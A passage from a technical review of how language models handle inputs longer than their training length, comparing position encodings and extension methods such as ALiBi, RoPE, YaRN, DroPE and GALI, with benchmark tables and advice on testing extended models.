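| Cap | $b(L)$, so it stops falling | Biases that bound far mass, such as ALiBi | 17 | +0.039 (+0.008 to +0.161) |
| Repair | $b(L) - 1.5\,[\ln(1+d) - \ln(1+L)]$ | Logarithmic biases | 8 | −0.200 (−0.312 to −0.008) |
| Window | $-m(d-L)$ | RoPE with no bias | 5 | −2.25 (−2.55 to −1.90) |

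Here $m$ is the geometric mean of ALiBi's slopes. The losses come from inputs 8 or 16 times the training length. All 30 models moved in the predicted direction. A cap raises perplexity by about 4% on average, a repair lowers it by 18%, and a window cuts it by a factor of more than nine. In the larger RoPE models, the window lowers the loss at eight times the training length from about 5.5 to about 3.0, close to their loss of 3.04 within the training length.

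The window is so effective because it removes nearly everything the model didn't see in training. It cut the far mass of the smaller RoPE models from 0.89 to 0.03. Keys beyond the training length add competitors and also sit at unfamiliar angles, so excluding them removes both causes at once, and we can't tell which did the damage. The edits also change attention entropy, and Lian cautions that they don't isolate far mass.

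A model can also lower its loss by keeping distant text from disturbing its predictions, even if it never uses that text. Lian tested whether models use distant text by planting an earlier copy of a passage's last 128 tokens and measuring how much the copy lowered the loss on those tokens. In models with ALiBi, the copy lowered it by 1.45 nats from half a training length back, by 0.08 from one training length back, and not at all from two. In models with CABLE, a learned bias that measures distance by content so that uninformative filler adds little, the copy still lowered the loss by 0.26 nats from two training lengths back. But models with CABLE found a fact hidden near the start of natural text only 5% of the time at four times the training length.

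### RoPE with a suitable bias

Lian's results with small models also complicate the explanation based on unfamiliar angles. The models have 25 million parameters and a training length of 512 tokens. Lian measured their loss at 512 tokens and their average loss across lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

| Position encoding | Loss at 512 | Average loss beyond | Far mass at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
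| RoPE alone | 3.474 | 3.865 | 0.68 |
| Learned logarithmic bias alone | 3.489 | 3.498 | 0.25 |
| RoPE and learned logarithmic bias | 3.461 | 3.432 | 0.37 |
| RoPE and ALiBi | 3.465 | 3.408 | 0.03 |

The rotation speeds are the same in all three RoPE models, so at 2,048 tokens their slow pairs reach the same unfamiliar angles, but only the model without a bias gets worse. ALiBi prevents this by leaving almost no attention at those distances. The result for the logarithmic bias is more surprising, because that model puts 37% of its attention beyond the training length, at angles that did not occur in training, and still predicts text better than at 512 tokens. New angles evidently do serious harm only when nothing else lowers the logits of the keys at those angles.

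However, these models had a bias from the start of training and may have learned to rely less on their slow pairs. The protection also fails at long enough lengths. At 16,384 tokens, a retrained version of the logarithmic model had a loss of 3.89.

Slowing the rotation can even hurt a model that doesn't need it. In Lian's models with 100 million parameters, adding YaRN to RoPE with ALiBi raised the average loss at two and four times the training length from 2.993 to 3.059.

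A related experiment changed the bias during training by forcing the learned exponents of a logarithmic bias above 1, the threshold for bounded far mass. At 32 times the training length, the loss was 0.575 nats lower than when the exponents were forced below 1. Far mass still grew by 0.044 between 4 and 16 times the training length, more than the limit of 0.02 Lian had set, because many heads' exponents settled barely above 1. Lian then used the bias formula alone to calculate how far above 1 the exponents needed to be to keep the growth under the limit, chose a minimum of 1.5, and trained new models.

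| Lowest allowed exponent | Loss at 512 | Loss at 16,384 | Growth in far mass, 4 to 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.444 | 3.427 | 0.032 |
| 1.25 | 3.445 | 3.395 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 3.448 | 3.385 | 0.004 |
| ALiBi, for comparison | 3.441 | 3.355 | −0.006 |

The chosen margin met the limit but slightly reduced performance within the training length. A margin of 0.25 also met the limit, which the calculation had not predicted, probably because most heads end up well above the minimum. ALiBi needs no margin and achieves an even lower loss.

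### Removing the position encoding after training

Methods that slow RoPE's rotation may cause some of the drift they are meant to correct. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, argue that this is unavoidable. To keep a slow pair's angle inside its trained range on an input $s$ times longer, a method has to slow that pair at least $s$-fold. Heads that match content rely mostly on the slow pairs, so slowing them changes these heads' logits, and the change grows with distance.

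At 8,000 tokens back, a distance within the training length, pair 43 of Llama 3 8B has turned 68°, and its cosine is 0.38. Halving its rotation speed reduces the angle to 34° and raises the cosine to 0.83. For a key that points the same way as the query in that pair, this raises the logit by 0.45 of the pair's strength. At 100 tokens back, the cosine is practically 1 at either speed.

Gelberg and colleagues show the effect in two heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, under YaRN with a scale factor of 2. The average attention of a head that follows position hardly changed, but in a head that matches content, the last token's attention shifted noticeably between the tokens around a planted fact. Two heads are thin evidence for a general claim, and the plots don't show whether the shift caused a wrong answer.

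Their method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE and then removes the rotation from every layer. A short training phase at the original length, called recalibration, then lets the model adjust. They keep RoPE for most of training because NoPE models learn more slowly. Early in training, all token vectors are nearly alike, so a model without position encoding attends almost uniformly and gets only a weak training signal for learning where to attend. In a model with about half a billion parameters, removing RoPE for the last 2 billion of 16 billion training tokens gave a perplexity of 21.73, compared with 21.72 when RoPE was used throughout and 23.77 when it was never used.

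DroPE retrieves facts well beyond the training length. The table gives the percentage of single planted facts found by versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model with a training length of 2,048 tokens. The first row shows what a model would score if it found every fact in the most recent 2,048 tokens and none earlier, with facts spread evenly through the text.

| Method | 2 × training length | 4 × | 8 × |
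|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on recent text only | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

YaRN's scores follow the first row closely, which fits Gelberg and colleagues' description of YaRN as cropping the text to a final stretch one training length long. But YaRN doesn't always act like cropping. The 345M full-attention model with YaRN found 92% of single facts at 4 times its training length and 74% at 8 times, where a cropped model would find 25% and 12.5%. That model had practised retrieval in training, and its answers were scored more leniently. Slowed rotation may shift attention in every model, but a model with strong retrieval heads can evidently compensate for much of the shift.

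DroPE also changes a good deal besides the angles:

- **Extra training.** SmolLM got between 30 and 120 billion further tokens, while the versions with NTK-aware scaling and YaRN got none. The half-billion-parameter models are a fairer test, since all of them saw 16 billion tokens. At twice their training length, on picking out the value for one key among four, DroPE scored 41.6%, NTK-aware scaling 19.4% and YaRN 0.5%. A model that never had RoPE scored 36.2%, so most of the advantage comes from the absence of rotation.
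- **Normalized queries and keys.** For SmolLM, Gelberg and colleagues rescaled queries and keys to a standard size to keep recalibration stable. Their check of this step compared training losses, and it wasn't needed at lower learning rates. It did not compare retrieval on long inputs.
- **A sharper softmax.** On longer inputs, they multiply the logits by a factor fitted to minimize perplexity at the target length. The factor is $1 + 0.412 \ln s$ for the half-billion-parameter model and $1 + 0.103 \ln s$ for SmolLM.

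At four times the training length, those factors are 1.57 and 1.14. Wang and colleagues needed a factor of about 1.5 for their NoPE model at the same ratio. Removing the rotation doesn't stop an attention row from getting longer, so a DroPE model still needs a remedy for dilution. Its scores reflect both the removal and the remedy.

The gains are also smaller on realistic tasks. Over all of LongBench, SmolLM averaged 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN. Llama 2 7B gained more on three selected LongBench tasks, averaging 26.1 with DroPE after recalibration on 20 billion tokens, compared with 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN.

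### How much change in position a model tolerates

If every change to positions damaged attention, no method that renumbers tokens could work without retraining, yet several do. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, offer an explanation. They fixed a query from a Llama model, computed its logit with each key at many made-up distances, and found that the result was close to a simple sum:

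$$s(q, k, d) \approx f(q, d) + g(q, k)$$

One term depends on distance and the other on content, and their sum correlates with the true logits at 0.959. This approximation works because a few slow pairs dominate the logit, and in those pairs the keys point in nearly the same direction, much like the tight clusters that Wertheimer and colleagues found. Rotating similar keys changes their logits by similar amounts, so a change in distance mostly raises or lowers a key's logit without altering how well its content matches the query.

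Models tolerate small errors in position. When Han and Ji shifted the position numbers of 10% of the keys by up to five places, accuracy on questions about research papers fell from 42.5% to 42.4%. When they shifted half the keys, it fell to 37.2%.

Han and Ji argue that, for longer texts, attention outputs stay within the range seen in training as long as the distances between queries and keys look like those in training. Some extension methods ensure this by assigning the largest trained distance to every key farther away than that. To test the idea, Han and Ji took individual queries and slid a window of keys and values, one training length long, along a longer text. They plotted each output along the two directions in which normal outputs vary most, and the outputs stayed within the region that normal outputs occupy.

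This doesn't contradict Gelberg and colleagues as much as it may seem to. Each window had a familiar number of keys at familiar distances, so neither cause of drift was present, and the test shows that attention works on new content in familiar positions. Slowing the rotation by half is also a far larger change than moving a few keys by five places, because the slow pairs then rotate a key 8,000 tokens back as if it were 4,000 back. A two-dimensional plot can also miss departures in the other dimensions.

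The correlation of 0.959 also leaves more room for drift than it appears to. About 8% of the variance in the logits is unexplained, so the typical error is 28% of their standard deviation. If the logits in a head had a standard deviation of 3, the error would be about 0.85, which would change one key's weight relative to another's by a factor of 2.3 after the softmax. Attention could therefore shift between the tokens of a planted fact, as in the Qwen head, even though position and content are nearly separate in the logits.

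## Benchmarks: how well drift predicts whether an extension method works

If drift matters, the extension methods that keep attention closest to a model's native pattern should also do best on long texts. Li and colleagues, who proposed GALI, reported both attention drift and task scores for six methods on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. GALI's attention stayed closest to the reference, and its task scores were usually, but not always, the highest.

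### GALI's scores

Li and colleagues used three benchmarks. They took 16 English data sets from LongBench, covering question answering, summarization, learning from examples, code completion and two synthetic tasks. The six data sets they took from L-Eval have fixed answers, such as exam questions and true-or-false questions about stories. They used PG19 to measure perplexity on 100 books published before 1919.

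In the table, "4K to 16K" means that a method could use only the model's first 4,096 positions and extended them to 16,384. An unmodified model can't fit the extra text, so it receives a shortened input.

| Method | LongBench, 4K to 16K | LongBench, 8K to 32K | L-Eval, 4K to 16K | L-Eval, 8K to 32K | PG19 perplexity at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.31 | 42.39 | 55.76 | 39.22 | |
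| NTK-aware scaling | 42.32 | 39.97 | 58.70 | 39.59 | 77.41 |
| Dynamic NTK scaling | 42.57 | 43.72 | 57.44 | 41.70 | 365.36 |
| YaRN | 43.08 | 43.61 | 57.60 | 43.40 | 11.18 |
| ChunkLlama | 42.94 | 44.44 | 56.25 | 41.33 | |
| SelfExtend | 45.04 | 45.28 | 58.55 | 40.96 | 10.91 |
| GALI | 46.22 | 45.38 | 59.21 | 42.79 | 11.05 |

The two L-Eval columns are not comparable because the 8K column leaves out three data sets whose inputs fit within the training length.

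When GALI extends a model's context from 4K to 16K, it beats the unmodified model by 7.9 points on LongBench, but 4.5 of those points come from one task, a synthetic test of picking out the right passage. GALI scored 95.5 on that task, while the unmodified model scored 23.5, probably because many passages were missing from its shortened input.

The other methods rank roughly as the attention comparison suggests. In that comparison, SelfExtend and ChunkLlama presumably lay between GALI and the three methods that change rotation speeds. On LongBench, when the context is extended from 8K to either 16K or 32K, GALI scores highest, followed by SelfExtend and ChunkLlama, then the three methods that change rotation speeds. Six methods in random order would match that pattern one time in 60. But the two runs share a model and most of their inputs, so they count as little more than one observation.

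The L-Eval results don't fit the pattern. When the context is extended from 8K to 32K, YaRN scores 43.40 and GALI 42.79, and SelfExtend falls below dynamic NTK scaling. YaRN's lead over GALI amounts to two or three answers out of 326 questions, so the two are effectively tied. Drift would have predicted a win for GALI, since YaRN's attention was clearly further from the reference.

With Llama 2 7B extended from 4K to 16K tokens, GALI scored 25.80 on LongBench, below the unmodified model's 27.22. No method beat the unmodified model in these runs. ChunkLlama matched it exactly on all 16 data sets, which suggests that the extension never took effect or that the table repeats a row. The set-up mattered more than the choice of method. SelfExtend's developers reported 34.62 for the same model and length, but Li and colleagues got 26.97 when they ran it.

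Li and colleagues say GALI got this result because Llama 2 makes poor use of the longer distances in its own training range. GALI spreads text over that whole range, so it reproduces the weakness. They didn't measure attention on Llama 2, so we don't know whether GALI stayed close to the native pattern on that model.

### The reference need not be the best target

The same problem appears in Llama 3. When extended to 16K, GALI scored 46.22 on LongBench starting from 4K positions and 45.17 starting from 8K. The 8K version keeps more of the model's native positions, so it should drift less, but it did worse. Every other method except ChunkLlama also did better from 4K, and NTK-aware scaling scored more than ten points higher.

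The most striking case is GSM, L-Eval's set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contains 16 worked examples and fits within Llama 3's training length, so no extension is needed. The unmodified model solved 58% of 100 problems. With NTK-aware scaling set up for 32K, which slows the slowest rotary pairs fourfold at every length, it solved 83%. The gain is far too large to be chance, and it came from a method that changes the model's native attention throughout the prompt.

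Li and colleagues attribute such gains to uneven training. Next-token prediction gives a model more practice with short distances than with long ones. An 8,192-token training input has 8,092 pairs of tokens 100 places apart but only 192 pairs 8,000 places apart. They argue that squeezing a text into a smaller range of positions helps because it shortens the distances between tokens to ones the model has learned better.

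Their results only partly support the second half. Two other L-Eval data sets also fit the training length, and the same scaling moved one from 61.88 to 63.86 and the other from 82.16 to 81.04. If models generally read compressed text better, both scores should have risen. The unmodified model also scores 75 on GSM when limited to 4,096 positions, although it presumably loses some of the worked examples. Shortening the prompt alone therefore recovers 17 of the 25 points. This could be because long distances hurt performance, but it could equally be because Llama 3 performs poorly with 16 examples.

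*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately departs from native attention. It drops a rotary pair's contribution to the logit for every key further back than one full turn of that pair. Beyond that distance the pair's angles repeat, so the pair's angle is the same for a key 10 tokens back as for one a full turn further back. In Qwen3-8B, a head that mostly attends to the previous token also leaks attention to a series of other fixed distances, and the change removed that leak.

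Without any training, it raised the average score on HELMET at 64K and 128K in four of five models.

| Model | Native | Each pair limited to one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Du and colleagues also varied the cut-off on Qwen3-8B at 32K, which is within that model's training length. The score peaked at slightly under one turn and fell when the model kept more, so native attention was not the best target there either. Llama 3.1 is the exception, and Du and colleagues list the variation between models as an open problem.

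Another experiment in the same paper shows why the choice of reference matters. Small models were trained on sequences of 2,048 numbers, each depending only on the four before it, and then tested on sequences twice as long. Attention on nearby numbers fell to 76.7% of its earlier level in the ordinary model and to 82.8% in the model trained with the cut-off, which also had a much lower loss at the longer length. The cut-off makes a model's attention less like that of an ordinary RoPE model but more stable as the input grows, and in this experiment the more stable model extrapolated better.

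The initial drift from the native pattern also doesn't predict which of two popular methods works better after further training. Zhong and colleagues found that Position Interpolation changed LLaMA-2's attention far more than YaRN did. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B further with each method, on the same billion tokens and at lengths of up to 32K. On RULER, the Position Interpolation model scored 84.56 at 4K and 57.66 at 32K, while the YaRN model scored 79.12 and 36.95. Further training apparently lets a model adapt to altered attention.

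### Perplexity and retrieval

Low perplexity is easier to achieve than good retrieval. Lu and colleagues give the clearest example, because their models differ only in the extension method and the training it requires. In their overview of results, Position Interpolation and YaRN both have a perplexity of 5.85, but the two methods' RULER scores at 32K differ by more than 20 points.

Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a good general guide, and across all ten of their extended models, lower perplexity does go with a higher RULER score, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. But the ten include plainly damaged models, with perplexities of 9.89 and 14.52. Among the five models with full attention and further training, perplexity lies between 5.79 and 5.93 and the correlation disappears. Perplexity therefore separates broken models from working ones but doesn't help to rank the working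 ones.

Perplexity can miss a model's failure to use distant text, because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which reads at most 4,096 tokens, has about the same perplexity as models with much longer windows. Gelberg and colleagues found that perplexity also stayed flat when they cropped long inputs to the training length, even though the model could no longer retrieve anything from the removed text.

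Suppose 20 tokens in a 32,768-token document depend on a distant fact, and losing the fact adds 5 nats to the loss on each. The average loss rises by 0.003 nats, which increases perplexity from 5.85 to 5.87. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more extreme result, that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input comes arbitrarily close to zero. It also argues that perplexity favours less confident models, especially on long inputs.

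One fix is to score only the tokens that depend on distant text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes one such measure, LongPPL, which tracks performance on long-text tasks much better than ordinary perplexity does.

A perplexity explosion does not always mean that an extension method will perform poorly on tasks. Li and colleagues call it a clear sign that one will, but in their results dynamic NTK scaling reaches a perplexity of 365 at 32K and still scores 43.72 on LongBench, against 42.39 for the unmodified model. The most likely explanation is a fault in the perplexity run, since *Jet-Long* reports an average perplexity between 9 and 13 for dynamic NTK scaling on three Qwen3 models at up to 128K.

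### Needle errors where entropy is high

Zhong and colleagues examined retrieval and attention together in versions of Llama 2 7B that they extended with Position Interpolation, YaRN and NTK-aware scaling and then trained further. The NTK version performed well on a perplexity test up to 128K tokens, and the other two did so up to about 62K. All three started to fail at much shorter lengths on a needle test, in which the model must recall one sentence from a long document. At the longest lengths, they failed at almost every position of that sentence.

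For each combination of document length and needle position, they calculated the average attention entropy while the model generated its answer. Most errors occurred where entropy was high. This held across lengths with the needle at the same relative depth, although longer attention rows alone would raise entropy. It also held across depths at the same length, which is a more informative comparison because the number of keys is the same.

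The result doesn't establish whether high entropy causes a failed search or results from one. A head that finds the needle concentrates its attention there, which lowers the entropy.

Zhong and colleagues then trained two NTK versions on the same number of tokens, one on 4K inputs and one on 32K inputs. The 4K version's entropy barely changed. The 32K version's entropy was mostly below 5 nats at about 64,000 tokens, equivalent to attending evenly to fewer than 150 of them, and the model found many more needles. Longer inputs train a model on both more keys and longer distances, so we can't tell from this comparison which one helped. Hu and colleagues' sharpening experiment is still the better evidence that flat attention can cause retrieval errors, and their NSA model shows that retrieval can also fail while entropy stays stable.

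### Newer models and longer inputs

Most of the evidence so far comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Jet-Long paper, from NVIDIA, tests the common methods on more recent models without further training. Jet-Long keeps the original positions for the last 2,048 tokens and groups earlier positions as SelfExtend does, using the smallest group size that fits the current input. The table gives average RULER scores.

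| Model and input length | Multiple of training length | Unmodified | YaRN | Dynamic NTK | ChunkLlama | SelfExtend | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 64K | 8 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128K | 16 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 64K | 2 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 77.6 | 64.6 | 73.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, 256K | 1 | 74.7 | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.4 | | 74.7 |
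| Qwen3-30B, 512K | 2 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 65.7 | | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, 1M | 4 | 26.8 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 56.9 | | 64.0 |

The people who ran these tests were promoting one of the methods, so they may have tuned the competing methods less. Comparisons among the competing methods are more trustworthy, and none of them is best in every test. SelfExtend scores almost twice as high as the other established methods on Llama 3 at 64K, but dynamic NTK scaling beats it on Qwen3-8B.

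YaRN lowers Qwen3-30B's score by 12.5 points at the training length and by 7.4 at twice that length, and raises it only at four times, so extending too early can hurt. A fixed YaRN setting slows the rotation for every input, whatever its length. The unmodified model still scores 67.2 at twice its training length and does not collapse as LLaMA 7B does.

Jet-Long also tested grouping positions right up to the query, with no protected window. This kept every distance inside the trained range, but Qwen3-8B's RULER score at 64K fell to 4.9 because neighbouring tokens shared the same distance. Protecting only the last 256 tokens raised the score to 83.5. These scores are for the base version of the model, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

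### Randomized YaRN

Further training usually works better than adjusting a finished model, but training on long inputs takes a lot of compute. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) trained on short inputs instead. For each input, they drew random positions from a longer range, sorted them to keep the tokens in order, and gave each token the YaRN encoding of its position. They widened the range during training. The method resembles the shifted positions that Chen, Zhang and their co-authors used for latent attention, but the gaps between positions fall throughout the text.

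They tested it on BABILong, where answering each question requires three facts hidden in long passages from books. The training set had 4,000 examples of up to 8K tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, whose training length is 32K tokens.

| Further training | Average, up to 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| None, with YaRN added | 23.9 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
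| Ordinary, no YaRN | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| With YaRN | 90.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| Randomized YaRN | 91.4 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that adding YaRN to a finished model does little, since the average score from 16K to 128K rises by only half a point. But the untrained model scores about 20% even when no filler surrounds the facts. It can't do the task at any length, so this test couldn't have shown a benefit from any extension method.

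The gain at 128K is convincing. No attention row in training had more than about 8,000 keys, so practice with more competing keys can't explain it. Exposure to unfamiliar positions can't fully explain it either, because the drawn positions in these runs reached only 16K, half the length on which Qwen2.5 was originally trained. The model may instead learn to rely less on exact distances, which would fit the loss of about four points on short inputs compared with ordinary training.

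Randomized YaRN also led on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one reply among similar ones in a long conversation. At 64K to 128K, Qwen2.5 scored 68.8 with Randomized YaRN and 44.1 when trained with YaRN alone, but this comparison used only about 30 conversations. On LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, Qwen2.5's advantage shrank to 1.5 points, or two questions out of 131.

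*Shuffle the Context* (2026) reports a similar benefit from an earlier method called PoSE, which splits each training input into chunks and leaves random gaps between their position numbers. A Llama model extended with YaRN scored 42.0 at 128K and 23.9 at 256K after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 58.2 and 43.2 after PoSE. In Mehta and colleagues' BABILong test, however, PoSE did worse than training with YaRN alone on two of three models.

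### What released models do

Developers of open-weight models handle long inputs in several ways, and you can't tell which from a model's advertised length. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use ordinary RoPE in pre-training, up to 32K tokens for Qwen2.5 and 40K for Qwen3-14B, and users commonly add YaRN at inference. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained Olmo 3 with YaRN in the full-attention layers only, with a scale factor of 8 and a native length of 64K. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in NVIDIA's tests has a native length of 256K.

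Rescaling is still common. Du and colleagues note that all five models they tested, from four developers, rescale their rotation speeds on long inputs. Such a model's "native attention" at 128K already includes the developer's rescaling, so drift measured against it shows only how far a new method moves from the developer's choice. NVIDIA avoided the problem in Nemotron Nano 2 by leaving position encoding out of the attention layers.

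Further training raises the length limit but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 2 at up to 32K with Position Interpolation and with YaRN, and both versions scored 0 on RULER at 64K. The version trained with Dynamic NTK scaling, which adjusts to each input, still scored 46.3.

### What to check before trusting an extended model

A user should first find out the longest input the developer trained the model on, and whether that training used the same rescaling as the released version. If the inputs fit within that length, a fixed extension should stay off, as YaRN's loss on Qwen3-30B shows. If they are more than about four times that length, some loss of performance is likely. Wertheimer and colleagues stopped their main comparisons at that ratio because methods that need no training generally degrade past it.

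Perplexity is a quick test, but only for collapse. A retrieval test should place facts at many depths, including well before the last N tokens, where N is the training length, because a model that has silently stopped using earlier text will still find everything in those N tokens. An extension method should score higher than a baseline that answers the same questions with the input cropped to those N tokens.

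Hu and colleagues' results on variable tracking show that finding one planted sentence is too easy, so the test should include several similar facts and at least one question that takes more than one step. Some published tasks are not useful for this purpose. Li and colleagues, who developed CoPE, found one retrieval task on which the methods scored almost the same and a mathematical task whose scores hardly changed with length.

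The test should also include the user's own short inputs, because an extension can worsen the model's performance on them without warning. Attention measurements are most useful after retrieval fails, to determine whether the model's attention flattened or went to the wrong text.

Finally, the test needs enough questions. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 60%, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between most methods on LongBench.
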